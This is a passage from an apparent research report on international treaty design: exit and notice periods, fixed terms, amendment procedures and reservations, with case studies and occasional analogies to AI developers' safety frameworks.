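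Koremenos and Nau found that agreements addressing an enforcement problem are more likely to have longer notice periods. To see why, suppose two countries have banned a weapon but may still prepare to build it, which would take each of them nine months. If one prepares in secret and then withdraws without notice, it gets a nine-month lead. Six months' notice cuts the lead to three months, and a year's notice removes it. People who rely on an AI developer's safety framework would similarly need notice so that they had time to respond before the protection disappeared.

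The other finding was that agreements addressing a commitment problem are more likely to have longer waiting periods. A government with a commitment problem, such as Mauritius in its 1973 treaty with France, wants to bind its successors so that others will rely on its promise. A notice period does little to solve this, because a later government can give notice and leave. A waiting period rules out withdrawal for several years, which may be long enough for investors to act on the promise. Koremenos's 2016 book reports the same two relationships.

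Both results make sense, but the evidence for them is fairly thin. Only about 85 of the 142 agreements (60 percent) have exit clauses, and these are spread over four fields. Most of the agreements are bilateral, so they end when one party leaves. Exit terms in a treaty with a hundred members may follow a different logic. The findings also depend on coders' judgements about which problem each treaty addresses.

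Huikuri and Shim studied why the same government accepts different exit terms from different partners. A country whose companies invest abroad wants a treaty that binds host governments, but the treaty also binds its own government. This especially worries democracies, because voters may later demand rules that harm foreign investors. Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power and Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes both led to costly claims. Huikuri and Shim therefore expected democratic investing countries to accept long commitments mainly when the host was an autocracy, which they considered more likely to seize property.

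The estimates support this. For an investing country with the highest democracy score, the main model implies that a treaty with a fully democratic host binds the parties for about 2.7 years less than a treaty with a fully autocratic one (10 × (0.042 × 10 − 0.154)). When the investing country was an autocracy, the host's political system made no detectable difference. The model covers 1,287 treaties and adjusts for which pairs of countries signed treaties at all. The 2.7-year difference is modest on a scale that runs to 51, and not much larger than the errors that overlapping notice periods could introduce. Those errors would bias the result only if they were more common with one kind of host.

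Treaties that left governments more room to regulate also tended to have shorter commitment periods, which is the opposite of what we would expect if negotiators treated the two kinds of flexibility as substitutes. A revised version of the study appeared as Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*.

### How often states leave, and why

Helfer used records from the UN, the ILO, the Council of Europe and other bodies to test scholars' long-held assumption that states hardly ever left treaties. The five-year totals in Helfer's 2005 article add up to 1,547 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, although Helfer's later chapters give 1,546. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, about 21 times for every exit. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about every ten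 days.

Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost at least one member state. Helfer infers that a few treaties each lost several members. This is probably right, but dividing the 1,546 exits by 191 would exaggerate the average, because those exits include departures from treaties dating back to 1900. Helfer's later summaries obscure this by describing all 1,546 as exits from the 5,416 treaties.

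States had left 14 percent of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, and a far smaller share of recent ones. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life", but the older treaties had also had more time to lose members. A treaty from 1947 had been open to withdrawals for more than fifty years, while one from 2003 might still have been in its waiting period. A fair comparison would look at treaties at the same age.

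Helfer groups the reasons for leaving into four situations, which can overlap:

- **Protest against a rule or institution.** In the late 1990s three Caribbean states left human rights treaties or complaint procedures after rulings that had in effect abolished the death penalty there.
- **Leverage.** The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, in the 1980s. The loss of American money put pressure on the organisation to change, and the United States later returned.
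- **Pressure from other states.** In the 2000s the European Union told countries applying for membership to leave their investment treaties with the United States. It later accepted amendments instead.
- **Replacement.** A state leaves an old treaty because it is joining a newer one on the same subject.

An exit to replace a treaty may leave a state's obligations as strong as before, but it counts the same as an exit in protest. The total of 1,546 exits therefore does not measure how much cooperation ended. A count of the times an AI developer retired a version of its safety framework would have the same limitation.

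In more recent data on investment treaties, Huikuri and Shim report 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021. India accounted for 75, Ecuador for 25 and Indonesia for 21, together more than two-thirds of the total. Helfer's data were not precise enough to show whether exits from multilateral treaties were similarly concentrated. *Constraints and incentives in the investment regime* (Huikuri 2022) finds that weaker states are better able to end or renegotiate investment treaties when their bargaining power grows relative to their partner's. So even when a clause gives both parties the same right to leave, one may be much freer to use it.

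### Do notice periods change what governments do?

A state can normally cancel its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so a notice period gives others time to change the government's mind. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, then cancelled the notice in March 2017 after a South African court ruled that the government could not give it without parliament's approval. If the withdrawal had taken effect at once, the ruling would have come too late to stop it.

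A government can also use the period to bargain. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which limited airlines' liability to passengers. It cancelled the notice after getting the changes it wanted.

Helfer's data cannot show how often states cancel a withdrawal notice before it takes effect, because the database leaves out cancelled notices. Those are the cases in which the notice period may have mattered. A better dataset would record the date of each announcement, formal notice, cancellation and departure separately.

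The United States gave the ILO two years' notice of withdrawal in the 1970s, left in 1977 and rejoined in 1980, so the notice period did not prevent the exit. Helfer's earlier work correctly describes this well-known departure and return, but a footnote in Helfer's 2019 lecture wrongly describes the United States as having stayed after the ILO changed its policies.

The effect of the Paris Agreement's exit terms is harder to judge. The United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days before President Joe Biden brought it back, and Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit terms "essentially muted the real impact" of the withdrawal. That is true of membership, but Trump had announced in June 2017 that the country would stop implementing the agreement that day. The waiting and notice periods kept the United States in the agreement but did not make its government pursue the national pledge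 it had submitted.

The same terms gave much less protection the second time. The United States had rejoined in February 2021, so its three-year waiting period was over when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it had to give only one year's notice. It left in January 2026, three years before the end of the presidential term, so no presidential election fell between the decision and the exit.

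Because of the threat from Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. All five had left by the end of February 2026. The convention requires six months' notice and a full explanation of the reasons. A state that is fighting a war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. The drafters presumably wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but the rule also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

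## How are time limits, renegotiation and amendment coded?

When one state withdraws from a treaty with many members, the others usually continue under the same rules. A time limit ends the treaty for all members, and an amendment changes the rules while the treaty continues. Coders can distinguish the main provisions for ending or changing a treaty by asking what happens if governments do nothing.

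| Provision | What the text sets up | If the parties do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Finite duration | An end date | The treaty ends |
| Automatic extension | A further term unless someone objects | The treaty continues for another term |
| Planned renegotiation | New bargaining by a certain date | The old terms lapse or continue, depending on the clause |
| Scheduled review | A meeting or report on how the treaty is working | The old terms continue |
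| Amendment procedure | A way to change the text at any time | The old terms continue |

A treaty can have a time limit, a renegotiation provision and an amendment provision at once, so each needs its own question, as in COIL's coding instrument. Automatic extension is the easiest to misclassify, because a treaty with a ten-year term that renews automatically has a stated end date but may last as long as a permanent one.

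The codes record what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what its parties later do. States also renegotiate treaties that do not provide for it. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, study when governments amend, update or replace their investment treaties, which requires data on these events as well as on treaty clauses.

The typical agreement in COIL has a finite duration. According to *The Continent of International Law*, over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones do. These are shares of documents, so they probably overstate how temporary cooperation is. Because COIL treats a renegotiated agreement as a new one, four successive coffee agreements have four chances of entering the sample, while a single permanent treaty would have one.

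### Why agree for only a few years?

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, argues that a fixed term can make a promise easier to keep when states do not know how an agreement will divide its gains. In the simplest version of the model, two states can either sign one agreement for two periods, or sign for one period, see how the gains are divided, and renegotiate. The argument differs from a common view in international relations that states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices, which would seem to favour permanent treaties.

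Suppose an agreement produces gains of 10 in each of two periods. Under its terms, state A is equally likely to get 8 each time, leaving 2 for state B, or to get 2 each time, leaving 8 for B. If they sign for both periods, A ends up with 16 or 4. If they renegotiate after the first period and split the second period's gains equally, A ends up with 13 or 7. The average is 10 in both cases, but a state that dislikes risk will prefer the narrower range. If the value a state places on its total gain rises with the square root of that total, renegotiation is worth up to 0.75 to each side.

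That figure depends on how uncertain the division is. If the only possible splits were 6–4 and 4–6, renegotiation would be worth only about 0.08, so even a modest loss from bargaining again would make the longer agreement better. Renegotiation would be worth nothing to a state that was indifferent to risk.

The expiry date matters because the state that did well in the first period does not want to give anything up. It accepts a new division because the old agreement has ended and it needs the other side's consent for another. A scheduled review would put less pressure on it, since the old terms would continue if the talks failed.

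Koremenos's model also includes "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If B got only 2 because of a drought, the agreement was not at fault and its division did not need changing in B's favour. The more noise there is, the less the parties learn from the first period and the less useful a short duration is.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 gave the treaty an unlimited duration. Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons objected to permanently giving up the option to acquire them before they knew how the treaty would affect their security and civil nuclear industries.

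The final text was a compromise. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and Article X required a conference 25 years later to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could make that decision for all of them. The parties could hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote and adopted disarmament principles and a stronger review process.

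Koremenos regards this as the solution the model predicts, and the sequence fits. The parties were uncertain about who would gain, limited their first commitment, watched the treaty operate and then made it permanent. But the states in the model bargain over a new division of the gains, whereas the 1995 conference could decide only how long the treaty would last and had no power under Article X to rewrite the obligations. Another possible explanation is that the nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty and worked hard to assemble a majority for it.

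A coder working from the text alone could reasonably record a finite first term, because Article X still provides for a decision on extension after 25 years, but the treaty has had no end date since 1995. A dataset could handle this by recording the original term and any later decision on extension separately, with the date of each.

### Does uncertainty explain fixed terms?

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the argument on a random sample of agreements from all four of COIL's issue areas. As in the worked example, finite terms were more common where uncertainty was greater and where states were more risk-averse, and less common where they were more burdensome to use.

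*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) explains that coders count an agreement as highly uncertain if shocks could substantially change the distribution of gains over time, or if nobody knows how the agreement will work in practice. About 60 percent of the 234 agreements in COIL qualify. One difficulty is that this definition could cover both lasting and temporary changes, which the 2001 model treats differently. In that model, a permanent shift in who grows the most coffee is a reason to renegotiate, but a single bad harvest is noise that makes renegotiation less useful.

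The international coffee agreements show how a series of short agreements can support long cooperation. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices, and a country's quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted room to expand. In Koremenos's account, a limited term made a deal possible because every country could accept its quota for a few years. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

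Koremenos was replying to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had measured how long American agreements remain on the official list of treaties in force. Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, which are less formal, and concluded that treaties signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos objected, persuasively, that this measure counts a planned ending as a failure, when an agreement may end because the parties have solved the problem. Among the 76 COIL agreements that include the United States, executive agreements were far more likely both to face high uncertainty and to have a finite term.

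Short terms may also ease bargaining. In another random sample, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long for agreements without a finite term as for finite and other short-term agreements. We would expect this if governments bargain harder over provisions that will last. However, governments may also choose permanent treaties for their most difficult subjects, which would take longer to negotiate whatever the duration.

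Habit may also explain some of the pattern. *Design in Context* (2014) points out that theories of rational design leave out earlier agreements between the same states, although a design that worked once should influence the next agreement. For example, the United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on surplus farm goods between the mid-1950s and 1967. The commodities and quantities changed each time, which supports Koremenos's argument, but a fixed term in the fourth agreement could result as much from the first three agreements as from uncertainty in 1967.

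### When do states change the rules, and when do they depart from them?

Thompson studied the climate negotiations from 1995 to 2001 using meeting records, government documents and interviews, because tests on finished treaties cannot show what negotiators had in mind. The central text is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions targets for industrialised countries.

Thompson distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. General uncertainty affects all the parties, as when nobody knows how severe global warming will be. It gives them reason to want transformative flexibility, which lets them change the rules for everyone as the science improves. Particular uncertainty affects some parties more than others, as when one country does not know how much its own emissions cuts will cost. That country has more use for adaptive flexibility, which lets it adjust while the rules stay the same.

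To address general uncertainty, the Kyoto Protocol set five-year commitment periods, after which states could renegotiate their targets, and required reviews of the treaty in light of new science. Every delegation's proposal included such reviews, making them almost the only provision with unanimous support.

The Protocol also left countries free to choose how to meet their targets. They could cut emissions at home, plant forests that absorb carbon, fund projects abroad or buy credits from other countries. Thompson calls this "means flexibility" and argues that earlier research had overlooked it. It is mainly adaptive, because each country can change its own mix of policies. But if many countries shift in the same direction, they change what compliance means in practice. A coder who looks only for escape, renegotiation and amendment clauses would miss means flexibility, so the coding also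 needs to record whether an obligation fixes only the result or also the method.

Governments' motives changed after 1997. They had clearer estimates of what the targets would cost them, and the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The Protocol could enter into force only if industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's emissions ratified it, and the United States accounted for about 36 percent. This made Japan, Canada and Russia almost indispensable, and they used their position to win large allowances for carbon absorbed by managed forests. Russia first obtained 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year, then threatened not to ratify and got 33 million. The largest allowance outside these three countries was Germany's, at 1.24 million.

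These concessions reduced the average target from 5.2 percent below 1990 levels to about 2 percent. The European Union and most developing countries had objected that counting such forests towards the first targets would be an indirect renegotiation. The parties made the change through detailed rules for implementing the Protocol, without changing the targets in its text, so a coder who read only the Protocol would record the original figures.

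The negotiating record shows that compliance costs and bargaining power mattered more than uncertainty in the later negotiations, and that governments can exaggerate uncertainty for their own purposes. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters repeatedly called for more study before negotiations began. A researcher who compared only uncertainty and outcomes would count the later negotiations as another success for the theory, because uncertainty persisted and flexibility increased.

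Thompson's link between kinds of uncertainty and kinds of flexibility is less secure. It comes from the same case that illustrates it, and the timing fits imperfectly, because the 1997 text already contained most of the means flexibility that later negotiations expanded. The link is worth testing on other treaties, but coders would first have to record whether uncertainty affected all the parties or only some.

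### What coders need to know about amendment

Coding a treaty's amendment procedure means recording who may propose a change, what majority must approve it, whether it binds parties that opposed it, and when it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls substances that damage the ozone layer, has two procedures for changing its terms, and each has to be coded separately.

| Question | Non-Proliferation Treaty: amendment | Montreal Protocol: adjustment | Montreal Protocol: amendment |
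|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose it? | Any party; one-third of the parties can require a conference | Any party | Any party |
| What majority must approve it? | A majority of all parties, including every nuclear power in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those voting |
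| Does it bind parties that opposed it? | No, only those that ratify | Yes | No, only those that ratify |
| When does it take effect? | Once a majority of parties, including the same two groups, has ratified | Normally six months after official notice | 90 days after two-thirds of parties ratify, unless the amendment sets another condition |

An adjustment can tighten the limits on substances the Protocol already controls. In 2007 the parties used one to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of coolants. Countries that had already accepted limits on HCFCs did not have to ratify the faster timetable. Adding new substances requires an amendment. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to control hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. This amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

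The Montreal Protocol limits what an adjustment can do and requires majorities in both groups of countries. These limits make the risk of being outvoted acceptable to governments that might well have refused it otherwise. Adjustments also avoid a weakness of ordinary amendments, which can leave parties bound by different versions of the same treaty for years.

An amendment can bind states that oppose it. Amendments to the UN Charter, for example, bind every member once two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified them. Coders therefore need at least three answers to the question about opponents: a change may bind only the states that ratify it, bind everyone once enough states have ratified it, or bind everyone without ratification.

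Many projects record much less, and some record only whether a treaty has an amendment procedure, which would give the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol the same code. A dataset listed by Université Laval, which covers amendment procedures in 847 environmental agreements, separates changes to the main text from changes to annexes. This distinction is useful because states often make technical annexes easier to change, but it would not by itself capture the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, since the timetables they alter are in the main text. An AI developer can change its safety framework without anyone else's vote, so the most useful questions for coding one are likely to be who proposes a change and when it takes effect.

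### When a treaty body can change the rules later

A state that joins a treaty with a powerful conference of the parties accepts some rules before they are written. *Design trade offs under power asymmetry* by Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock, the study of 2,090 environmental agreements described earlier, treats flexibility clauses as insurance for weaker states in this position. A powerful state may promise not to dominate the conference, but weaker states have little reason to believe the promise, because it will be hardest to keep when the stakes are highest.

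Of these agreements, 865 create a collective body or give new functions to an existing one. The study found more flexibility where such a body coincides with unequal power, but its flexibility index also counts permission to make reservations, a minimum period of validity under five years, and a fixed but renewable duration. Agreements score between 0 and 3 out of a possible 6, with an average of 0.88. A higher score may therefore reflect a renewable term rather than any provision for escape or exit. Testing the insurance argument more directly would require analysing each kind of clause separately.

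Laurens's *A springboard or a safeguard?* defines adaptability as design that anticipates or eases joint adjustment of a treaty. It codes 1,137 environmental agreements signed between 1945 and 2015 on 11 yes-or-no items, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Items | Share of agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | National reports, impact assessments, reviews, joint research institutions | 38% |
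| Outside feedback | Public participation; scientific, advisory or stakeholder committees | 19% |
| Planned change | Procedures for amendments and for additions such as protocols or annexes | 55% |
| Institutions | Intergovernmental committees, secretariats, subsidiary bodies | 43% |

Only 8 percent of the agreements have at least one item from each of the four groups, and 26 percent have none of the items. Laurens separates adaptability from flexibility because changes that states agree on together can leave them with stricter obligations. An index that added amendment procedures to escape clauses would count a way of tightening a treaty as a way of loosening it.

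Laurens tested whether states make treaties adaptable because they trust each other and want to build closer cooperation, or because they distrust each other and want a safeguard. The results support the second explanation. With other factors held at their averages, the probability that an agreement uses all four groups falls from 9 percent to 2 percent as the parties' voting in the UN General Assembly moves from least to most similar. The parties' shared experience of earlier environmental agreements had a weaker effect. Deeper agreements were more adaptable. Unequal power had no clear effect, although Laurens had expected it to increase adaptability.

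The largest difference, a fall in probability from 14 percent to 3 percent as cultural similarity rises, is less convincing because Laurens measures similarity by the number of world regions represented, which also reflects how many states take part. A treaty among a hundred states needs a secretariat and regular meetings whether or not its members trust one another. The analysis separates bilateral from multilateral agreements, but that does not distinguish a treaty among five neighbours from one that covers most of the world.

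A treaty that scores zero can still change, because the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend it by agreement. The 1970 convention on hunting and bird protection between Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg has none of the 11 items, but the three governments have amended it several times through a committee of ministers that they had set up under a different treaty.

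## How are reservations and other one-sided statements coded?

When a government joins a treaty, it can change its own obligations by filing a reservation, whereas amending the treaty requires the agreement of other states. Researchers separately code what the treaty's text permits and what governments have filed. Neither can be inferred from the other, since a treaty may allow reservations even if no government has filed one.

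### What the treaty permits

Helfer notes that some treaties prohibit reservations, others allow them only to particular clauses, and others set substantive conditions. A treaty can combine these approaches. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, the UN's main treaty on women's rights, prohibits any reservation that is incompatible with its object and purpose. It also lets a state opt out of the duty to let the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, settle disagreements about the treaty. If a state opts out, the other parties don't owe it that duty either, and it may cancel the opt-out at any time by notifying the UN Secretary-General. *Reservations and Declarations*, a compilation of such provisions, includes the opt-out clause. The Convention's Optional Protocol, which lets individuals complain to a committee,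 permits no reservations.

Coders therefore need a separate question for each kind of limit. They also need a code for treaties that do not mention reservations, because the Vienna Convention still permits reservations that are compatible with such a treaty's object and purpose.

A treaty can ban reservations and still let a state limit its obligations through a one-sided declaration. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, prohibits reservations in Article 120. But Article 124 let a state joining the Court declare that it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes for its first seven years as a member, and France and Colombia did so. A coder who read only Article 120 would wrongly record that every state joined on the same terms.

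### What governments file

Right to Education, a human rights organisation, defines a reservation as a statement, "however phrased or named", meant to change a provision's legal effect for the state making it. It defines an interpretative declaration as a statement meant only to clarify what a provision means. Governments choose their own labels, so coders have to look at what a statement would do. In the Belilos case of 1988, the European Court of Human Rights decided that a Swiss "interpretative declaration" on the right to a fair trial was a reservation. It then found the reservation invalid and held Switzerland to the full provision.

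Other statements limit a treaty's domestic effect without changing the state's duties to other countries. Goldsmith notes in *The Unexceptional U.S. Human Rights RUDs* that the United States has consistently attached reservations, understandings and declarations (RUDs) when ratifying human rights treaties. In several cases it declared the treaty "non-self-executing", so American courts will not apply it unless Congress passes a law to implement it. A dataset limited to reservations would omit this declaration, although it may matter more than any of the reservations to someone suing the government.

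COIL's coding instrument sorts reservations by how they limit a provision. The table illustrates each type with a hypothetical reservation to a ban on child labour. The last two columns show numbers of agreements, calculated from the percentages in Koremenos's 2009 working paper, *The Continent of International Law*.

| What the reservation does | Imaginary example | Human rights agreements (of 8) | Security agreements (of 3) |
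|---|---|---|---|
| Limits how long the provision applies | "The ban applies to us for ten years" | 0 | 0 |
| Delays it until a date | "The ban applies to us from 2035" | 0 | 0 |
| Delays it until conditions are met | "The ban applies once every district has a school" | 1 | 0 |
| Releases the state completely | "The ban does not apply to us" | 3 | 2 |
| Other | | 3 | 1 |

These 11 agreements were the only ones with reservations, about 8 percent of the sample. Koremenos describes complete release as the most common type in both fields, but among the human rights agreements it ties with "other". With so few agreements, we can infer little about reservations in general from the percentages. None of the 11 had a reservation that set a time limit or delayed a provision until a fixed date, although an insurance theory would lead us to expect some governments to ask for more time.

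The types also do not separate narrow reservations from sweeping ones, so a simple count would give both equal weight. Saudi Arabia's general reservation to the women's convention, quoted in OpenGlobalRights' *The world is marching towards—not away from—universal human rights*, denies any obligation to observe terms that contradict "the norms of Islamic law". It could affect almost any article, and other governments cannot tell which ones. One of Monaco's reservations excludes only the right to choose one's surname. (OpenGlobalRights attributes this reservation to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but the article it cites is in the women's convention.)

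One remedy is to code each provision separately. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) did this for nine human rights treaties, recording whether each state had reserved against each paragraph that imposes an obligation. Their data can show which obligations states avoid, although coders still need a rule for how many paragraphs a general reservation like Saudi Arabia's covers.

### Why economic agreements have so few

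According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, 1 percent of the economic agreements and 32 percent of the human rights agreements in COIL's larger sample had reservations when they entered into force. Those percentages work out to one of 103 economic agreements and 13 of 41 human rights agreements.

The number of parties probably explains part of the gap. Many economic agreements are bilateral, and a government that wants different terms in a bilateral treaty can negotiate them. If it announces them afterwards, it is in effect proposing a new treaty. A fairer comparison would leave out bilateral agreements in both fields.

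Reciprocity may explain some of the rest. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation changes the provision for both sides, so the other parties owe the reserving state no more than it owes them. Parisi and Sevcenko (2002), in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21 (1)*, looked to this article to explain why states make relatively few reservations even though the law favours states that make them.

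Suppose complying with a provision leaves a state 3 points worse off, and its partner's compliance leaves it 5 points better off. A reservation gains the state 3 points but loses it 5, because it also releases the partner, so the state ends up 2 points worse off. If the partner still had to comply, the state would gain 3 points. Human rights treaties are closer to this second case. A government that reserves against a ban on torture loses nothing it values when other governments owe it less, and those governments will not start torturing their own citizens in response.

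Reciprocity does not deter every state. If mutual compliance brings one state a burden of 6 and a benefit of 5, that state gains 1 by making the reservation, while a partner with the original figures loses 2. *The Hidden Bias of the Vienna Convention* (2011) finds in a formal model that the rule gives a strategic advantage to states with high burdens and low benefits.

A report for the United Nations International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adds that governments are most eager to limit their obligations when a treaty is especially sensitive or demanding, or when it applies one set of rules to states in very different situations. Large human rights treaties often fit both descriptions.

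COIL's figures probably understate how many human rights treaties end up with reservations, because they include only reservations attached by the time a treaty enters into force. For example, the women's convention entered into force in 1981, but Saudi Arabia did not join until 2000, so the figures would omit any reservation it attached on joining.

### Do reservations show good faith or empty the promise?

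In 1951, the International Court of Justice considered reservations that several states had made to the Genocide Convention. The majority allowed reservations that were compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, so that more states could join. *Reservations to Human Rights Treaties* (2011) quotes a joint dissent by four judges, who thought it better to lose a state as a party than to let it insist on changing the terms over other states' objections.

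Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested these opposing views by comparing the reservations, understandings and declarations that states had attached to six core human rights treaties. Liberal democracies should have more if reservations are a legitimate way to accommodate differences and the countries that use them are mostly those that take human rights seriously, but fewer if reservations mainly weaken the treaties. Neumayer found that liberal democracies had more than other countries did.

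This is good evidence against the idea that reservations come mainly from governments with no interest in complying. It also resembles the earlier finding that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to file derogations. A government whose judges will enforce a treaty has more reason to deal with conflicts between the treaty and its own law before ratifying than a government that can ignore its judges.

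But the number of statements does not measure how much they reduce a state's obligations. A democracy might attach five technical statements to a treaty while another government attaches one that defeats the treaty's purpose. The critics could therefore be right about the worst reservations even if Neumayer's result holds.

A government can take a treaty seriously without wanting to do what it requires. McKibben and Western (2020), in *'Reserved Ratification'*, argue that governments often ratify human rights treaties that conflict with their policies, and enter reservations to prevent the challenges they expect. Such a government expects the treaty to have consequences but intends to keep its policy anyway. Its reservation can therefore be evidence both that the treaty matters and that the government has protected itself from it.

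### Changing a reservation later

After joining a treaty, a state can normally narrow its reservations but not expand them. Under the Vienna Convention, it can withdraw a reservation at any time without other states' consent, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Pakistan joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 2010 and withdrew most of its reservations in 2011, after many governments objected. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide to reservations, any other party can object to block a state from adding a reservation late or widening an existing one, unless the treaty allows the change.

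Trinidad and Tobago tried to get around this restriction. In 1998 it announced its withdrawal from the Covenant's First Optional Protocol and rejoined with a reservation that excluded complaints from prisoners facing execution. The UN Human Rights Committee held the reservation invalid the next year, and the government left the Protocol for good in 2000. A dataset with separate files for withdrawals and reservations would record the exit, the return and the reservation, but it would not show that the government left and rejoined to add the reservation unless the entries were linked by state and date.

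### Declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction

States can also write commitments entirely by themselves. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, a state may consent in advance by declaring that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same commitment. Each state drafts its own declaration and may exclude certain disputes or set a time limit.

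Some governments reserve the right to change their declarations at any time. The United Kingdom's 2017 declaration allows it to add, amend or withdraw exclusions, effective as soon as it notifies the UN Secretary-General. That declaration also added an exclusion for most disputes about nuclear weapons, less than three years after the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom over nuclear disarmament.

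Portugal accepted the Court's jurisdiction in December 1955 but reserved a similar right to exclude any category of dispute by notice. Three days later it sued India over access to Portuguese enclaves. India argued that this reservation made Portugal's declaration invalid. The Court upheld the declaration in 1957, reasoning that a notice could affect only future cases, not those already before it.

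The United States had given itself less freedom. Its 1946 declaration would last five years, and then until six months after notice "to terminate this declaration". On 6 April 1984, expecting Nicaragua to sue over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, it notified the UN that the declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately and for two years. Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April.

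The United States made two main arguments about the notice period. First, it had modified its declaration rather than terminated it, and the six months' notice applied only to termination. Second, Nicaragua's own declaration had no notice period, so Nicaragua could have left at once, and reciprocity gave the United States the same right against Nicaragua.

In its ruling of November 1984, the Court rejected both arguments. It held that states are free to decide whether to make such declarations and on what conditions, but a government that has promised six months' notice must give it, whether it is modifying its declaration or ending it. Reciprocity applied to the substance of what each state had accepted, not to the formal conditions for ending it. It was also unclear whether Nicaragua could have ended its own declaration immediately. By analogy with treaties, good faith seemed to require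 reasonable notice even for a declaration with no stated term, and three days would not have been reasonable.

The judges voted 11 to 5 that the two countries' declarations gave the Court jurisdiction. The United States refused to take part in the next stage of the case. In October 1985 it announced that it was ending its declaration altogether, and this time it gave the six months' notice. The case continued, and the Court ruled largely in Nicaragua's favour in June 1986.

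A coder reading the American declaration in 1983 could reasonably have entered "six months" for termination and "no notice" for modification. After the ruling, both entries should be "six months", although the wording was the same. The notice period kept the United States under the Court's jurisdiction only briefly, but it gave Nicaragua time to bring a claim that the United States could not then remove.

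### Promises outside any treaty

A government can bind itself without a treaty or a Court declaration. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to rule against French atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974, while the cases were pending, the French president and ministers said publicly that that year's tests would be France's last in the atmosphere. The Court held that these statements were legally binding, although nobody had accepted them or offered anything in return. It added that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider.

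The International Law Commission summarised this area of law in ten guiding principles in 2006. A public declaration may bind a state if it shows an intention to be bound and is clear and specific, and in cases of doubt others should interpret it narrowly. Under the tenth principle, the state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Three considerations help to decide whether a revocation would be arbitrary:

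- any terms in the declaration about revoking it;
- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it;
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Courts do not readily find that a statement is binding. In a 1986 border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court held that a remark Mali's president had made to a journalist was not a legal commitment. The two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one, whereas France could not easily have made one with every state affected by its nuclear tests. A coder would therefore have to decide whether a statement is binding before asking how the party that made it may change it, and that decision depends heavily on context.

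### National pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement permits no reservations, but each party writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. Parties must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. They are not legally required to meet the targets they set. Under Article 4.11, a party "may at any time adjust" its pledge "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

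Lawyers disagree about whether this wording forbids a government from weakening its pledge. Those who think it does argue that permission to adjust in one direction would be pointless if parties could adjust in either, and they cite the rule that successive pledges should become stronger. But Susan Biniaz, formerly the US State Department's lead climate lawyer, and Daniel Bodansky argued in 2017 that the article encourages stronger pledges without prohibiting weaker ones. The article contains no express ban, and negotiators considered stricter language but left it out.

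The second reading seems to fit the text better, but the treaty's overall design gives some support to the first. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that successive pledges must become more demanding over time. This makes a weaker new pledge harder to defend, but it does not directly settle whether a party may weaken an existing pledge between submissions.

The disagreement mattered in 2017, when the Trump administration was deciding whether to leave the agreement. Some officials argued for leaving because, in their view, the United States could not lawfully lower its pledge. A rule that only allows governments to strengthen their commitments may therefore make a reluctant government more likely to leave.

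### Notice, direction and reliance

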